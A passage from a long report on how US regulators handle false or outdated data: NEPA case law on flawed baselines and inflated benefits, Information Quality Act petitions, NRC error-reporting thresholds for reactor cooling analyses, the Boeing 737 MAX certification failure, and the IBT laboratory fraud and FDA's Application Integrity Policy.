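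Motz contrasted the case with an earlier one about a toll road in California, in which planners had also assumed in their data that the road would exist. In that case, 98.5 percent of the land in the affected area had existing or committed uses that did not depend on the road, so the same false assumption could hardly have changed the result.

Judge Motz ruled that the agencies violated NEPA by hiding their assumption that the baseline included the project and by answering questions about it falsely. She expressly left open whether they could use the planners' data. The Center for Progressive Reform's *40 Years Hasn't Taught Some Agencies Much About NEPA* read the ruling more broadly, to mean that an agency always violates the statute when its baseline improperly includes the project.

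In July 2012 the agencies withdrew their approval. They built a new baseline without the road and reported that the travel-time and land-use projections were identical to the original ones. In May 2014 they approved the road again. An expert for the conservation groups criticised their continued reliance on the earlier data, but the Fourth Circuit upheld the approval in June 2016 in *Clean Air Carolina v. North Carolina Department of Transportation*. If the new calculation was right, the agencies lost almost four years over an error they could have admitted with little consequence when the Fish and Wildlife Service first asked.

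### Inflated benefits on the Hughes River

Officials overstated the benefits of a dam on the North Fork of the Hughes River in West Virginia, whereas the Monroe error understated a project's harm. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, hired two West Virginia University professors to value the recreation that a new 305-acre lake would provide. The Service's specialists had warned that it must count net benefits, and the contract also required this. That meant subtracting visits that people would otherwise have made to other lakes or to the free-flowing river. The professors calculated gross benefits but described them as net, and the Service used their figure in its EIS.

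| Average annual value in the EIS | With recreation | Without recreation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $6,913,700 | $4,724,800 |
| Costs | $3,403,900 | $3,403,900 |
| Benefits minus costs | $3,509,800 | $1,320,900 |

Recreation accounted for $2,188,900 of the benefits, or about 32 percent. As the table shows, the dam's benefits would still have exceeded its costs if its recreational value had been zero. Judge Hall made this point in his dissent in the Fourth Circuit's *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Glickman* (1996), and argued that the law does not require a perfect economic study.

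Judge Hamilton, writing for the majority, held that the economic assumptions were "so distorted as to impair fair consideration" of the environmental harm. Officials had to weigh the dam's benefits against its environmental damage as well as its cost in dollars, and the dam would flood 3.4 miles of a river with 22 species of freshwater mussel. A surplus of $3.5 million a year might seem worth that damage when $1.3 million would not. The planners had also based the size of the lake on projected recreation, and the Corps had cited the university's figure when it issued its permit. The majority therefore found the error serious enough to violate NEPA without having to find that a correct figure would have stopped the dam. I think the majority's argument is stronger, though Hall's arithmetic is right.

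The case also shows what counts as an adequate response to experts who disagree with an agency. EPA had warned the Corps that a reservoir would allow zebra mussels, an invasive species that kills native mussels, to infest the river. Richard Neves, a fisheries professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, consulted five other experts and reported that the river would not become heavily infested without the dam. He gave the Corps their telephone numbers. Instead of calling them, a Corps biologist spoke twice by telephone with colleagues in the agency's water quality section, who thought all waters would become infested anyway, perhaps from anglers' bait buckets.

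Hamilton held that two telephone calls were not the "hard look" that NEPA requires. Under *Marsh*, an agency may prefer its own qualified experts, but the Corps had not recorded its colleagues' qualifications or any real reasoning, and had not answered Neves's main point. Hall thought the warning was late rather than new, because nobody had mentioned zebra mussels while the Conservation Service was preparing the EIS.

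The agencies then commissioned new studies and published a supplement in February 1998. They predicted that the lake would have too little calcium and too low a pH for zebra mussels to thrive. They also put the net recreation benefits at $2,577,189 a year in 1996 prices, more than the gross figure the court had rejected as inflated. The new analysts had counted additional kinds of benefit, including the lake's value to people who would not use it. The opponents objected to the method, but the court deferred to the agencies and allowed the dam (*Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Johnson*, 1999, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter). An agency that has to correct one part of an estimate can thus also revise other parts, and courts will generally accept the result if the method is reasonable.

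### Must the error be deliberate?

In *Hughes River*, the majority found a violation without suggesting that any official had meant to mislead the public. Twenty-four years earlier, federal judge G. Thomas Eisele in Arkansas had applied a test that agencies could meet more easily. In February 1971, he had stopped work on the Gillham Dam on the Cossatot River because the Corps was relying on a 12-page EIS. The Corps replaced it with one of about 200 pages, plus some 1,150 pages of appendices, at a cost of about $250,000. Opponents argued that the new version was still biased.

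In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Corps of Engineers of US Army* (1972), Judge Eisele of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that NEPA forbids an environmental impact statement that is "consciously slanted or biased", and he stressed the word "consciously". He reasoned that Congress must have expected good faith rather than neutrality, because it had assigned these statements to the agencies that wanted to build the projects. He found that the Corps had acted in good faith and lifted his injunction.

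Two of the Corps's statements were in dispute. The Corps had claimed that a wide range of river flows would support good canoeing, but it had not consulted an expert canoeist. One who testified put the best range at 200 to 400 cubic feet per second and said the dam would make conditions less favourable. The Corps had also written that Arkansas had not asked for the Cossatot to become a protected scenic river. The state's planning director had recommended the river for consideration in a June 1971 letter, but when the Corps asked for a copy, another state official replied that the letter "did not specifically recommend" protection. Resolutions in the legislature also appeared to favour the dam.

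The Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1972), a short summary of the case, reports that Eisele found both statements wrong and excused them because nobody had made them consciously. But in the opinion, Eisele said he could not find that the Corps had arbitrarily misstated the facts about canoeing, or that the statement about Arkansas was untrue. The case is therefore poor authority for allowing an agency to leave a proven falsehood in an EIS if the mistake was innocent.

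Eisele's test would still allow an honest error as large as the one in the Hughes River figures. He thought this tolerable because opponents could take new information to senior officials, the President or Congress after the agency had finished its EIS. In the Monroe case, outsiders asked the agencies the right question several times and got false answers. The later decisions, including Griesa's finding that the Westway officials "knew, or should have known", depend more on what the agency had reason to know and how the error affected the decision. That approach fits NEPA's purpose better, because a false baseline misinforms the public equally whether its author is dishonest or careless.

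### What survives of these rules

Much of the law behind these cases has changed since 2023. For more than four decades, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, bound every federal agency. *NEPA's Scientific and Information Standards*, by Feldman and Nichols, describes them as they stood in 2017. Agencies had to ensure the scientific integrity of their analysis, identify their methods and sources, and discuss responsible opposing views. If they lacked information essential to a reasoned choice, they had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. In either case, they had to disclose the gap and explain why it mattered. The regulations also contained an express rule on supplements.

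In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, Congress amended NEPA to require agencies to ensure the professional and scientific integrity of their environmental documents and use reliable data. It did not add a general rule on supplementing environmental documents, but it did add one for programmatic reviews, which are broad assessments that agencies reuse for many later projects. An agency can rely on such a review for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise about the significance of adverse effects. After five years, it must re-examine the analysis and its underlying assumptions before using it again.

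In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had directed CEQ to issue its regulations. CEQ withdrew them effective 11 April 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule in January 2026. The duty to supplement should survive, because in *Marsh* Stevens derived it from the statute and cited the regulations only as support. The duty to set out opposing views is less secure, because without the regulation a challenger has to rely on the general requirement that agencies examine the relevant evidence and explain their decisions, or on the particular agency's procedures.

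Agencies began replacing their National Environmental Policy Act procedures in the summer of 2025. The Federal Highway Administration kept its rule in its regulations, and must supplement an environmental impact statement (EIS) when new information would mean significant impacts that the EIS did not evaluate. The Departments of the Interior and Energy moved most of their procedures into guidance documents, which are easier to change and may be harder for opponents to enforce. Several agencies issued their changes as interim rules, so anyone challenging an EIS needs to check which text applied on the date of the decision.

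Judges have also become more deferential. Feldman and Nichols had found that courts had been examining agencies' data and models more closely since at least 1998, which they called a "harder look". The Supreme Court moved firmly in the other direction on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had faulted the project's EIS, which was more than 3,600 pages long, for analyzing too little of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts must defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an EIS if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily justify overturning a project's approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might have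 rejected the project after a fuller analysis.

*Seven County* concerned how much an agency must study, and no party defended a number known to be false. Kavanaugh's deference covers judgments, and it is hard to see how denying what a baseline contains could be a reasonable judgment. The Monroe plaintiffs could probably still prove a violation today, but getting the approval set aside might be harder, since the agencies could argue that they would have built the road anyway, as they eventually did. The Hughes River plaintiffs would face the same argument, and Hall's arithmetic would support it. In practice, this raises the standard for a material error from one that distorted the decision towards one whose correction might have reversed it.

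### Petitions under the Information Quality Act

Someone who finds a false number in a federal document can also ask the agency to correct it without going to court. The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a spending law that Congress passed in December 2000, created this route. It required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidelines on the quality of information that agencies publish. Each agency then had to set up a procedure for "affected persons" to seek corrections.

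The Information Quality Act lets "affected persons" seek corrections, and agencies read that phrase broadly to include companies, campaign groups and individuals who use the information or stand to gain or lose from it. The petitioner has to identify the information and show why it falls short of the information quality guidelines. OMB told agencies in 2019 to answer within 120 days in most cases and to respond point by point to the arguments about data. A petitioner who loses can ask the agency to reconsider. If a draft is already open for public comment, agencies usually treat the complaint as a comment on the draft.

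Unlike the duty in *Marsh*, this procedure applies even when no federal action remains. A petitioner can challenge a number in an EIS years after the agency approved the project. But a successful challenge changes only the published information, and the agency doesn't have to reconsider the permit or funding that relied on it.

Courts have mostly refused to review agencies' answers to correction petitions under the Information Quality Act. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged statements by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and sought data from a trial the institute had funded. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case because the Act gives private parties no legal right to information or to its correctness, so the two groups had suffered no injury that a court could remedy.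 The D.C. Circuit took the same view of the Act in 2015. An agency can therefore reject a well-founded petition with little legal risk, unless the disputed number also supports a regulation or permit that the petitioner can challenge under another law.

Supporters regard the procedure as an inexpensive check on bad data, and it has sometimes worked that way. In 2004, PEER and Andrew Eller, a Fish and Wildlife Service biologist, petitioned the Service over its science on the endangered Florida panther. Among other errors, the Service had judged the panthers' habitat from where they rested by day, although they are most active at night, and had assumed that every known panther was a breeding adult. These inputs made the panther look more secure than it was while officials were reviewing development in its habitat. The Service conceded errors in 2005.

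Critics see the petitions mainly as a way for industry to delay regulation. In 2004 the journalist Rick Weiss reviewed the first 20 months of petitions for the Washington Post and identified 39 with potentially broad economic or regulatory effects. Regulated companies, trade groups or their lobbyists had filed 32 of them. In one, makers and users of the weedkiller atrazine argued that EPA should not cite evidence of hormonal effects in frogs until it had an officially validated test for them. They were objecting to the use of uncertain evidence, not identifying a known-false input. Each such petition takes staff time, and an agency may soften a finding to avoid a dispute.

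Both accounts fit the record, because the Act uses the same procedure for a wrong number and for a disputed inference. Asking each side for its evidence separates errors from disputes fairly well. In the panther case, the Service could not defend its figures once someone pointed out the problem, while on atrazine, scientists on both sides had studies to cite.

### The 2025 science order

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that created another way to correct scientific information. It requires agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent about error and uncertainty, open to challenge and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings, within legal limits. Each agency head must assign a senior political appointee to oversee complaints that staff have broken these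 rules, and the appointee's procedures must provide for correcting the science.

Many scientists who support the order's principles object to how it enforces them. Thousands signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use the order to discard findings they disliked and punish the people who produced them. The administration replied that it was responding to a loss of public trust and well-documented failures to replicate research. The order gives examples of poor practice, including a federal assessment of the lobster fishery's threat to right whales that relied on worst-case assumptions. A court had rejected that approach in 2023.

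The order also directs agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. A petitioner could cite that language against a cautious value even if the agency had labelled it correctly. The order contains no comparable warning about inputs that make a project look safer than it is, though the general rules on transparency and uncertainty still apply to them.

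The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation published plans that August. The plans describe training, peer review and data-sharing, but contain little information on how many false inputs anyone has corrected. Like most executive orders, this one creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court. A judge is no more likely to act against an agency that ignores a complaint under the order than against one that rejects a petition under the Information Quality Act.

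## How do nuclear and aviation regulators handle errors in safety analyses?

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency judges whether new information is significant, and a court may review that judgment years later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves less to judgment for one important calculation. A plant must report errors in it within 30 days if they exceed a limit set in degrees Fahrenheit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no comparable threshold when Boeing made a flight-control system on its 737 MAX more powerful. Boeing had not corrected the old figure in its safety assessment before the first of two MAX crashes.

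### The temperature limit

Nuclear fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding, which are cooled by flowing water. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the cladding heats up even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel continues to release heat. The emergency core cooling system then pumps in more water. Engineers can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working reactor, so they calculate how hot the cladding would get. They have to consider breaks of many sizes and locations, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe in the cooling system.

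Section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires that the calculated peak cladding temperature not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C) (eCFR, the government's online text, as of 17 July 2026). It also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form when the hot metal reacts with steam. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the system must be able to remove heat for as long as the fuel produces it.

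Engineers make the calculation with what the rule calls an evaluation model, which includes the software, its assumptions, the values of all the parameters, and the procedures for handling inputs and outputs. A wrong parameter therefore counts as an error even if the code runs correctly. The rule also applies to errors in applying a sound model and to deliberate changes in the model.

### What a plant must do about an error

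When the company that holds a plant's licence discovers any error, however small, that affects the temperature calculation, it must estimate the effect and report it to the NRC at least once a year. If the error is significant, the company must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or for other action needed to show compliance.

An error is significant if it changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F. Several smaller errors and changes are significant together if the sum of their absolute magnitudes exceeds 50°F. Suppose an analysis gives a peak of 2,050°F. Engineers then find one error whose correction raises the result by 40°F and another whose correction lowers it by 30°F:

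net change = +40 − 30 = 10°F

reportable total = |+40| + |−30| = 70°F

The corrected temperature is 2,060°F, only 10°F above the original and still 140°F below the limit. The company must still report within 30 days, because the absolute sizes of the changes add up to 70°F, which is above the 50°F threshold. The table compares this case with two others.

| Effect of correcting the errors | Corrected peak | Reportable total | What the company must do |
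|---|---|---|---|
| +40°F | 2,090°F | 40°F | Include it in the annual report |
| +40°F and −30°F | 2,060°F | 70°F | Report within 30 days, with a schedule for reanalysis |
| +160°F | 2,210°F | 160°F | Also propose immediate steps to comply, and report under the rules for safety events |

The NRC adopted these reporting requirements in 1988, after some commenters had asked it to relax or drop them. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, restates the agency's reasons. Significant errors raise doubts about the whole model. Even a trivial error means that the plant is relying on something other than what the NRC reviewed and accepted. And some errors arise because engineers have used a model outside its intended range.

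These reasons explain why errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Two opposite errors of 40 and 30 degrees give the NRC more reason to distrust a model than one error of 10 degrees, although the final temperature is the same. Errors that offset each other for one pipe break may add up for another. Because the errors are added together, an engineer can't dismiss each one separately as immaterial, as the official could with the two 1.2-fold errors in the chemical plant example.

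The rule also requires a company that has designed a standard reactor to report errors both to the NRC and to any applicant or licence holder that relies on the design. At Westway, by contrast, the Corps of Engineers received the contractor's fish data only if the Project chose to pass them on.

The 30-day deadline applies to the report, and the new analysis can take much longer. The NRC has accepted schedules of up to four years, which plants may revise as conditions change. It has also accepted reanalyses much narrower than a full run of the model. The plant can keep operating in the meantime if it remains within the limits. A wait of years seems reasonable at 2,060°F but less so at 2,190°F, and the NRC expects schedules to reflect the remaining margin.

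The NRC interprets the rule as requiring a schedule for reanalysis after every significant error, even one that leaves the temperature below 2,200°F. Some companies had concluded that they owed no reanalysis in that case, which the NRC calls a misconception. It interprets the phrase "taking other action" as referring to prompt correction at a plant that has exceeded a limit.

### The general duty to be accurate

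Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations requires the information a nuclear plant's operator gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". If the company identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety, or for the common defence and security, it must notify the NRC within two working days.

That second duty has a large gap, because under the NRC text a company violates it only by failing to report information that the company itself "has identified as having a significant implication". An engineer may know that a figure is wrong, but the two-day reporting period doesn't start until someone at the company recognises that the error is significant. A manager can delay the start indefinitely by never asking for an assessment. Section 50.46 is harder to evade because it requires the company to estimate the effect of each error to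 determine whether it is significant.

A company can break the accuracy requirement by submitting a materially false figure, even if it doesn't realise the figure is false. The notification duty excludes information that a company must already provide under other reporting rules (FindLaw, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, updated to January 2025). Errors in the cooling analysis therefore follow the timetable in section 50.46.

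### The proposed changes of 2026

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures on reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The 50°F rule remained in force in July 2026, and the package would not amend section 50.9. Anyone relying on these provisions after the end of 2026 should check whether the commissioners have acted.

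The package would add section 50.46a, an alternative to the cooling rule that plants could apply to use. It would keep the 50°F trigger and the sum of absolute values for smaller pipe breaks, but give companies 60 days to report instead of 30. The NRC argues that the accidents that set the limit at many plants are very unlikely, that the extra time could make reports more accurate, and that 60 days matches its deadline for written reports of safety events. The NRC would also replace the single 2,200°F limit with limits it approves for each fuel design.

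The proposal would also address a gap in the present 50°F trigger, which covers only changes in the calculated peak temperature. An error may mean that the cladding stays hot for longer than the engineers calculated, which oxidises more of the metal and can weaken it, while the peak temperature barely changes. Section 50.46a would therefore add a second trigger for errors that change the calculated oxidation by more than one percentage point.

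For the largest breaks, which the NRC expects no more than once in 100,000 years at a given reactor, the draft replaces the number with a judgment. An error would be significant if it caused "a significant reduction in the capability" to meet the cooling requirements. In its explanation, the NRC wrote that the numerical triggers would still apply to these breaks unless a plant defined its own criteria, but the draft regulation omits this default. If the final text also omits it, companies and inspectors could reasonably disagree about which errors to report.

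Companies that design standard reactors would also report fewer errors. They would record most errors internally, where NRC inspectors could find them, and the first company to apply for a licence using the design would have to submit a sound analysis. The NRC sees no safety benefit in earlier reports, since no operating reactor would yet rely on the faulty calculation. The NRC is probably right about immediate danger, but the change would remove a routine way for it to notice that a designer's models are often wrong.

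### How the 737 MAX assessment went uncorrected

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle more like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing used that limit in the safety assessment it gave the FAA.

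Test flights then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended the system to low-speed flight and raised the limit on stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing also removed a condition that had kept MCAS from activating in gentler flight. A single faulty sensor could now trigger the system repeatedly, moving the stabiliser further each time.

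The 0.6-degree figure had been correct for the original design, so in securities-law terms Boeing at first had a duty to update it. Once Boeing used the old assessment to certify the new design, the figure was false for the aircraft the FAA was approving.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they did not. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities had already found in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents submitted to the FAA, and that separate groups had received information about it in fragments.

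The FAA said in 2019 that the change had not required a new safety assessment. The change concerned lower speeds, and engineers regarded high-speed cruise as the most critical phase of flight because small stabiliser movements have a large effect there. Boeing had also concluded that making the system stronger did not put a malfunction into a more serious hazard category. On this view, the old figure was out of date but did not materially affect the assessment.

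That conclusion also depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended stabiliser movement, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result. The staff found no evidence that these employees had told the agency.

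On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then told pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December, its analysts recalculated the risk and estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the MAX fly while Boeing revised the software. It grounded the aircraft only on 13 March 2019, three days after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed following a similar failure, killing 157 people.

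### The criminal case

Prosecutors concentrated on the FAA group that set training requirements. Boeing wanted the group to accept a short computer course instead of expensive simulator sessions. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the group's officials and had told them that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. In November 2016, after MCAS activated at low speed in a simulator session, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

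In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had then kept the information from the group. The FAA's training report, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS, and neither did airlines' manuals. On these admitted facts, a statement that its author had believed turned out to be false, and he did not correct it while the officials were still relying on it.

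A Texas jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never properly told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. The verdict means that the government failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the FAA had accurate information.

The case against Boeing itself ended without a conviction. Under the 2021 settlement, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if it met the terms for three years. In May 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken those terms by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too small a role in overseeing the company. In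 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement with Boeing that required no guilty plea, and on 6 November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but concluded that he had no authority to refuse it. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in the Fifth Circuit.

### The disclosure duties of 2020

Before any of these settlements, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information", including the functions and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. MCAS closely fits that description. Manufacturers must also submit safety assessments of such systems and disclose any failure they expect to have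 hazardous or catastrophic results.

The Act expressly requires a manufacturer to keep this information current by telling the FAA about newly discovered information, or a change in design or analysis, that would "materially alter" an earlier submission. The manufacturer must therefore both correct and update what it has submitted. This duty applies even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, so an engineer cannot satisfy it by telling a colleague who acts for the agency. Knowing violations can lead to civil penalties.

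Congress left the form and timing of disclosure to the FAA and set no numerical threshold, so manufacturers must still judge what would materially alter a submission. Boeing would have struggled to argue that raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees left its description of MCAS materially unchanged, even if it believed the hazard category was the same. For a subtler change, an engineer could still reason as Boeing did in 2016.

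### Numerical triggers and judgments of significance

A numerical trigger on the stabiliser limit would have caught the MCAS change. The new limit was more than four times the old one, and an engineer could have compared the two without predicting how pilots would react. A numerical trigger also protects employees who report errors. A manager may overrule an employee's opinion that an error is "significant", but an employee who reports that the total has reached 70°F is applying a rule. Inspectors can check the arithmetic afterwards.

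Whether a reporting threshold catches an error depends heavily on what it measures. The NRC's trigger applies to an output, the calculated temperature. The nearest equivalent at Boeing was the hazard category, and a trigger based on it would have failed because Boeing's faulty assumption about pilots kept the category the same. When engineers use a flawed model to estimate how much an error matters, the model's other flaws can hide the error's effect. A trigger based on inputs avoids this problem but produces more reports about changes that don't affect safety. AI regulators would face the same choice if they adopted a threshold for evaluation results.

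A fixed number also does not account for how close a plant is to the limit of 2,200°F. At a plant with a calculated peak of 1,500°F, a 60°F error requires a report within 30 days even though the corrected result would still be 640°F below the limit. At 2,190°F, an error of only 15°F would put the plant over the limit. To cover the second case, the NRC treats any breach of the limit separately, whatever the size of the error. In the first case, it accepts some paperwork of little value in order to learn that the model is unreliable.

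Companies may also disagree about which baseline to use, which the NRC lists among the common sources of confusion in the present rule. The draft alternative would tie the baseline to the values in a plant's current safety report. Even with an agreed baseline, the company estimates the effect of its own errors. An engineer under pressure has a reason to arrive at 48°F rather than 52°F, although the annual report gives the NRC a chance to question the figure.

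The NRC's package would let companies propose alternatives to many of the agency's numerical safety criteria, partly because, as Power Magazine reported, the limits reflect what engineers knew when the agency wrote them. Better models may well justify different limits, but a company that can negotiate its own criterion for a reportable error has more room to classify an inconvenient error as insignificant.

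Some serious errors cannot be measured by a single number. The NRC gives the example of a mistake in calculating how boron, which reactors use to control the nuclear reaction, builds up in the core after an accident. Such a mistake could make the timing in the operators' emergency instructions wrong without raising the peak temperature. Similarly, correcting a measurement that a technician fabricated may change the result by less than one degree, but the regulator may still have to suspend approvals that relied on the technician's work.

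A sensible rule would set a numerical threshold above which companies must report errors, and add a general duty to report significant errors that the threshold misses. The NRC's regulations have this structure, but the notification duty in section 50.9 is weak because it covers only what the company chooses to identify as significant. It would be stronger if it covered any error that a competent engineer would recognise as significant, and if companies had to record their reasons for deciding that a known error was not significant.

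## What happens to approvals that rested on false data?

A regulator that learns of false data must decide how to handle approvals it has already granted and applications it is still reviewing. When US officials discovered in the 1970s that a laboratory had been faking safety tests, they left most of the affected pesticides on sale while manufacturers repeated the tests. In January 2026, Japan's nuclear regulator stopped reviewing two reactors because it no longer trusted the operator's documents. Regulators have tended to be strictest when the product or plant was not yet in use.

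### The pesticides that stayed on sale

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), the largest private testing laboratory in the United States, carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for manufacturers and government agencies, more than a third of all the tests in the country's private laboratories. In 1976, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors on a routine visit found that IBT's raw data did not match its reports, according to *Testing fraud* (2005) by Monsanto, an IBT customer. EPA then ordered an audit of all the IBT studies supporting pesticide registrations, the licences that manufacturers need to sell pesticides.

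The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that EPA had found 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals invalid. Later histories often put the number of invalid studies at 618 of 867 audited, or 71 percent. The two counts probably cover different sets of studies.

EPA had known for years that the problem was large. At a meeting in 1978, it accepted that more than 80 percent of IBT's test results were invalid, according to Common Dreams' *“Poison Papers” Snapshot* (2017), a campaigning article based on the meeting's transcript. An official named Arnold said that replacing all the data was in nobody's interest, because IBT had performed many of the studies satisfactorily. Arthur Pallotta, a consultant to EPA's pesticide office, said that few of the studies were free of discrepancies, errors and omissions. Arnold's argument is hard to reconcile with a failure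 rate of more than 80 percent, although a study with errors can still support its conclusion.

The law gave EPA a better reason for leaving the products on sale. To cancel a registration, the agency first had to present a case that the pesticide posed an unreasonable risk, and a worthless study left the pesticide's safety unsupported without providing evidence of risk. In 1978 Congress also allowed EPA to demand new data and suspend the registration of any company that failed to supply them.

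EPA also risked disrupting much of American farming at once. Hoffman's *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* lists atrazine, captan, carbaryl, 2,4-D and paraquat among about 200 other active ingredients that IBT had studied in the early 1970s. Four former IBT employees were indicted in 1981 over cancer tests in mice on two further pesticides, and EPA asked the manufacturer to repeat the tests. A jury convicted three of the four in 1983.

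That July, seven years after the inspection, EPA set manufacturers a deadline and warned that it would suspend the registrations of those who missed it. A rodent cancer study takes about two years, so the experiments alone do not explain the delay. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept selling the pesticides and farmers kept using them, exposing workers and consumers to chemicals whose safety nobody had properly tested.

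The scandal also changed how laboratories work. FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978. EPA proposed its own after the IBT allegations and adopted them in November 1983 (EPA 1983). According to EPA (2014), they matched FDA's requirements as far as EPA's different statutes allowed. The rules require each study to have a written protocol and a named director. The laboratory must keep the raw data, and a quality assurance unit separate from the study staff must check the work. An inspector can then compare a report with the records behind it, which is how FDA caught IBT.

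The rules depend on someone making that comparison. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that EPA inspected 51 to 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of an estimated 1,400 whose studies supported pesticide applications. At that rate, EPA would need 17 to 27 years to inspect each laboratory once. It also cut the inspection programme's budget and staff by about half over the period.

### FDA's integrity policy

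FDA took a harder line after its own scandal. In July 1988, a House subcommittee began investigating generic drug makers. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities and eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), a guide for agency staff.

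On 10 September 1991, FDA published *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy*, now usually called the Application Integrity Policy. If an applicant has submitted fraudulent data, made untrue statements of material fact or offered bribes, FDA may conclude that it can't trust some or all of the applicant's other submissions. It then investigates whether the data are valid, and can defer its scientific review in the meantime. While FDA was drafting the policy, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet quoted an agency official who described the policy's purpose as making sure that data are valid before FDA relies on them.

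This is the opposite of the position EPA took with IBT. Once FDA has good reason to distrust an applicant, the applicant has to restore that trust, even if FDA hasn't shown that a drug is dangerous or that the data in a particular application are false. The applicant normally does this by cooperating with the investigation, removing the people responsible from any influence over its data, hiring outside auditors, and correcting or withdrawing the affected applications. FDA publishes the names of companies under the policy in its *Application Integrity Policy List*.

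FDA took into account patients who need a drug with no good substitute. In a letter reported by Pink Sheet, an FDA official named Holcombe wrote that the agency would generally not suspend review of an innovative drug that might offer an important medical advantage over existing products. The agency could review the science while it checked the data. Under its old system for rating new drugs, FDA would ordinarily have deferred review only of those rated C, which offered little or no therapeutic gain.

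The policy has less effect on drugs already in use. In February 2009, FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from a factory in Paonta Sahib, India, after concluding that its owner, Ranbaxy, had falsified test results. But FDA advised patients to keep taking the factory's medicines, because it had no evidence that they were harmful and stopping treatment could cause harm. Federal law does let FDA withdraw a drug's approval because the application contained an untrue statement of material fact, without proof that the drug is unsafe, but FDA must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

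### A retracted review of glyphosate

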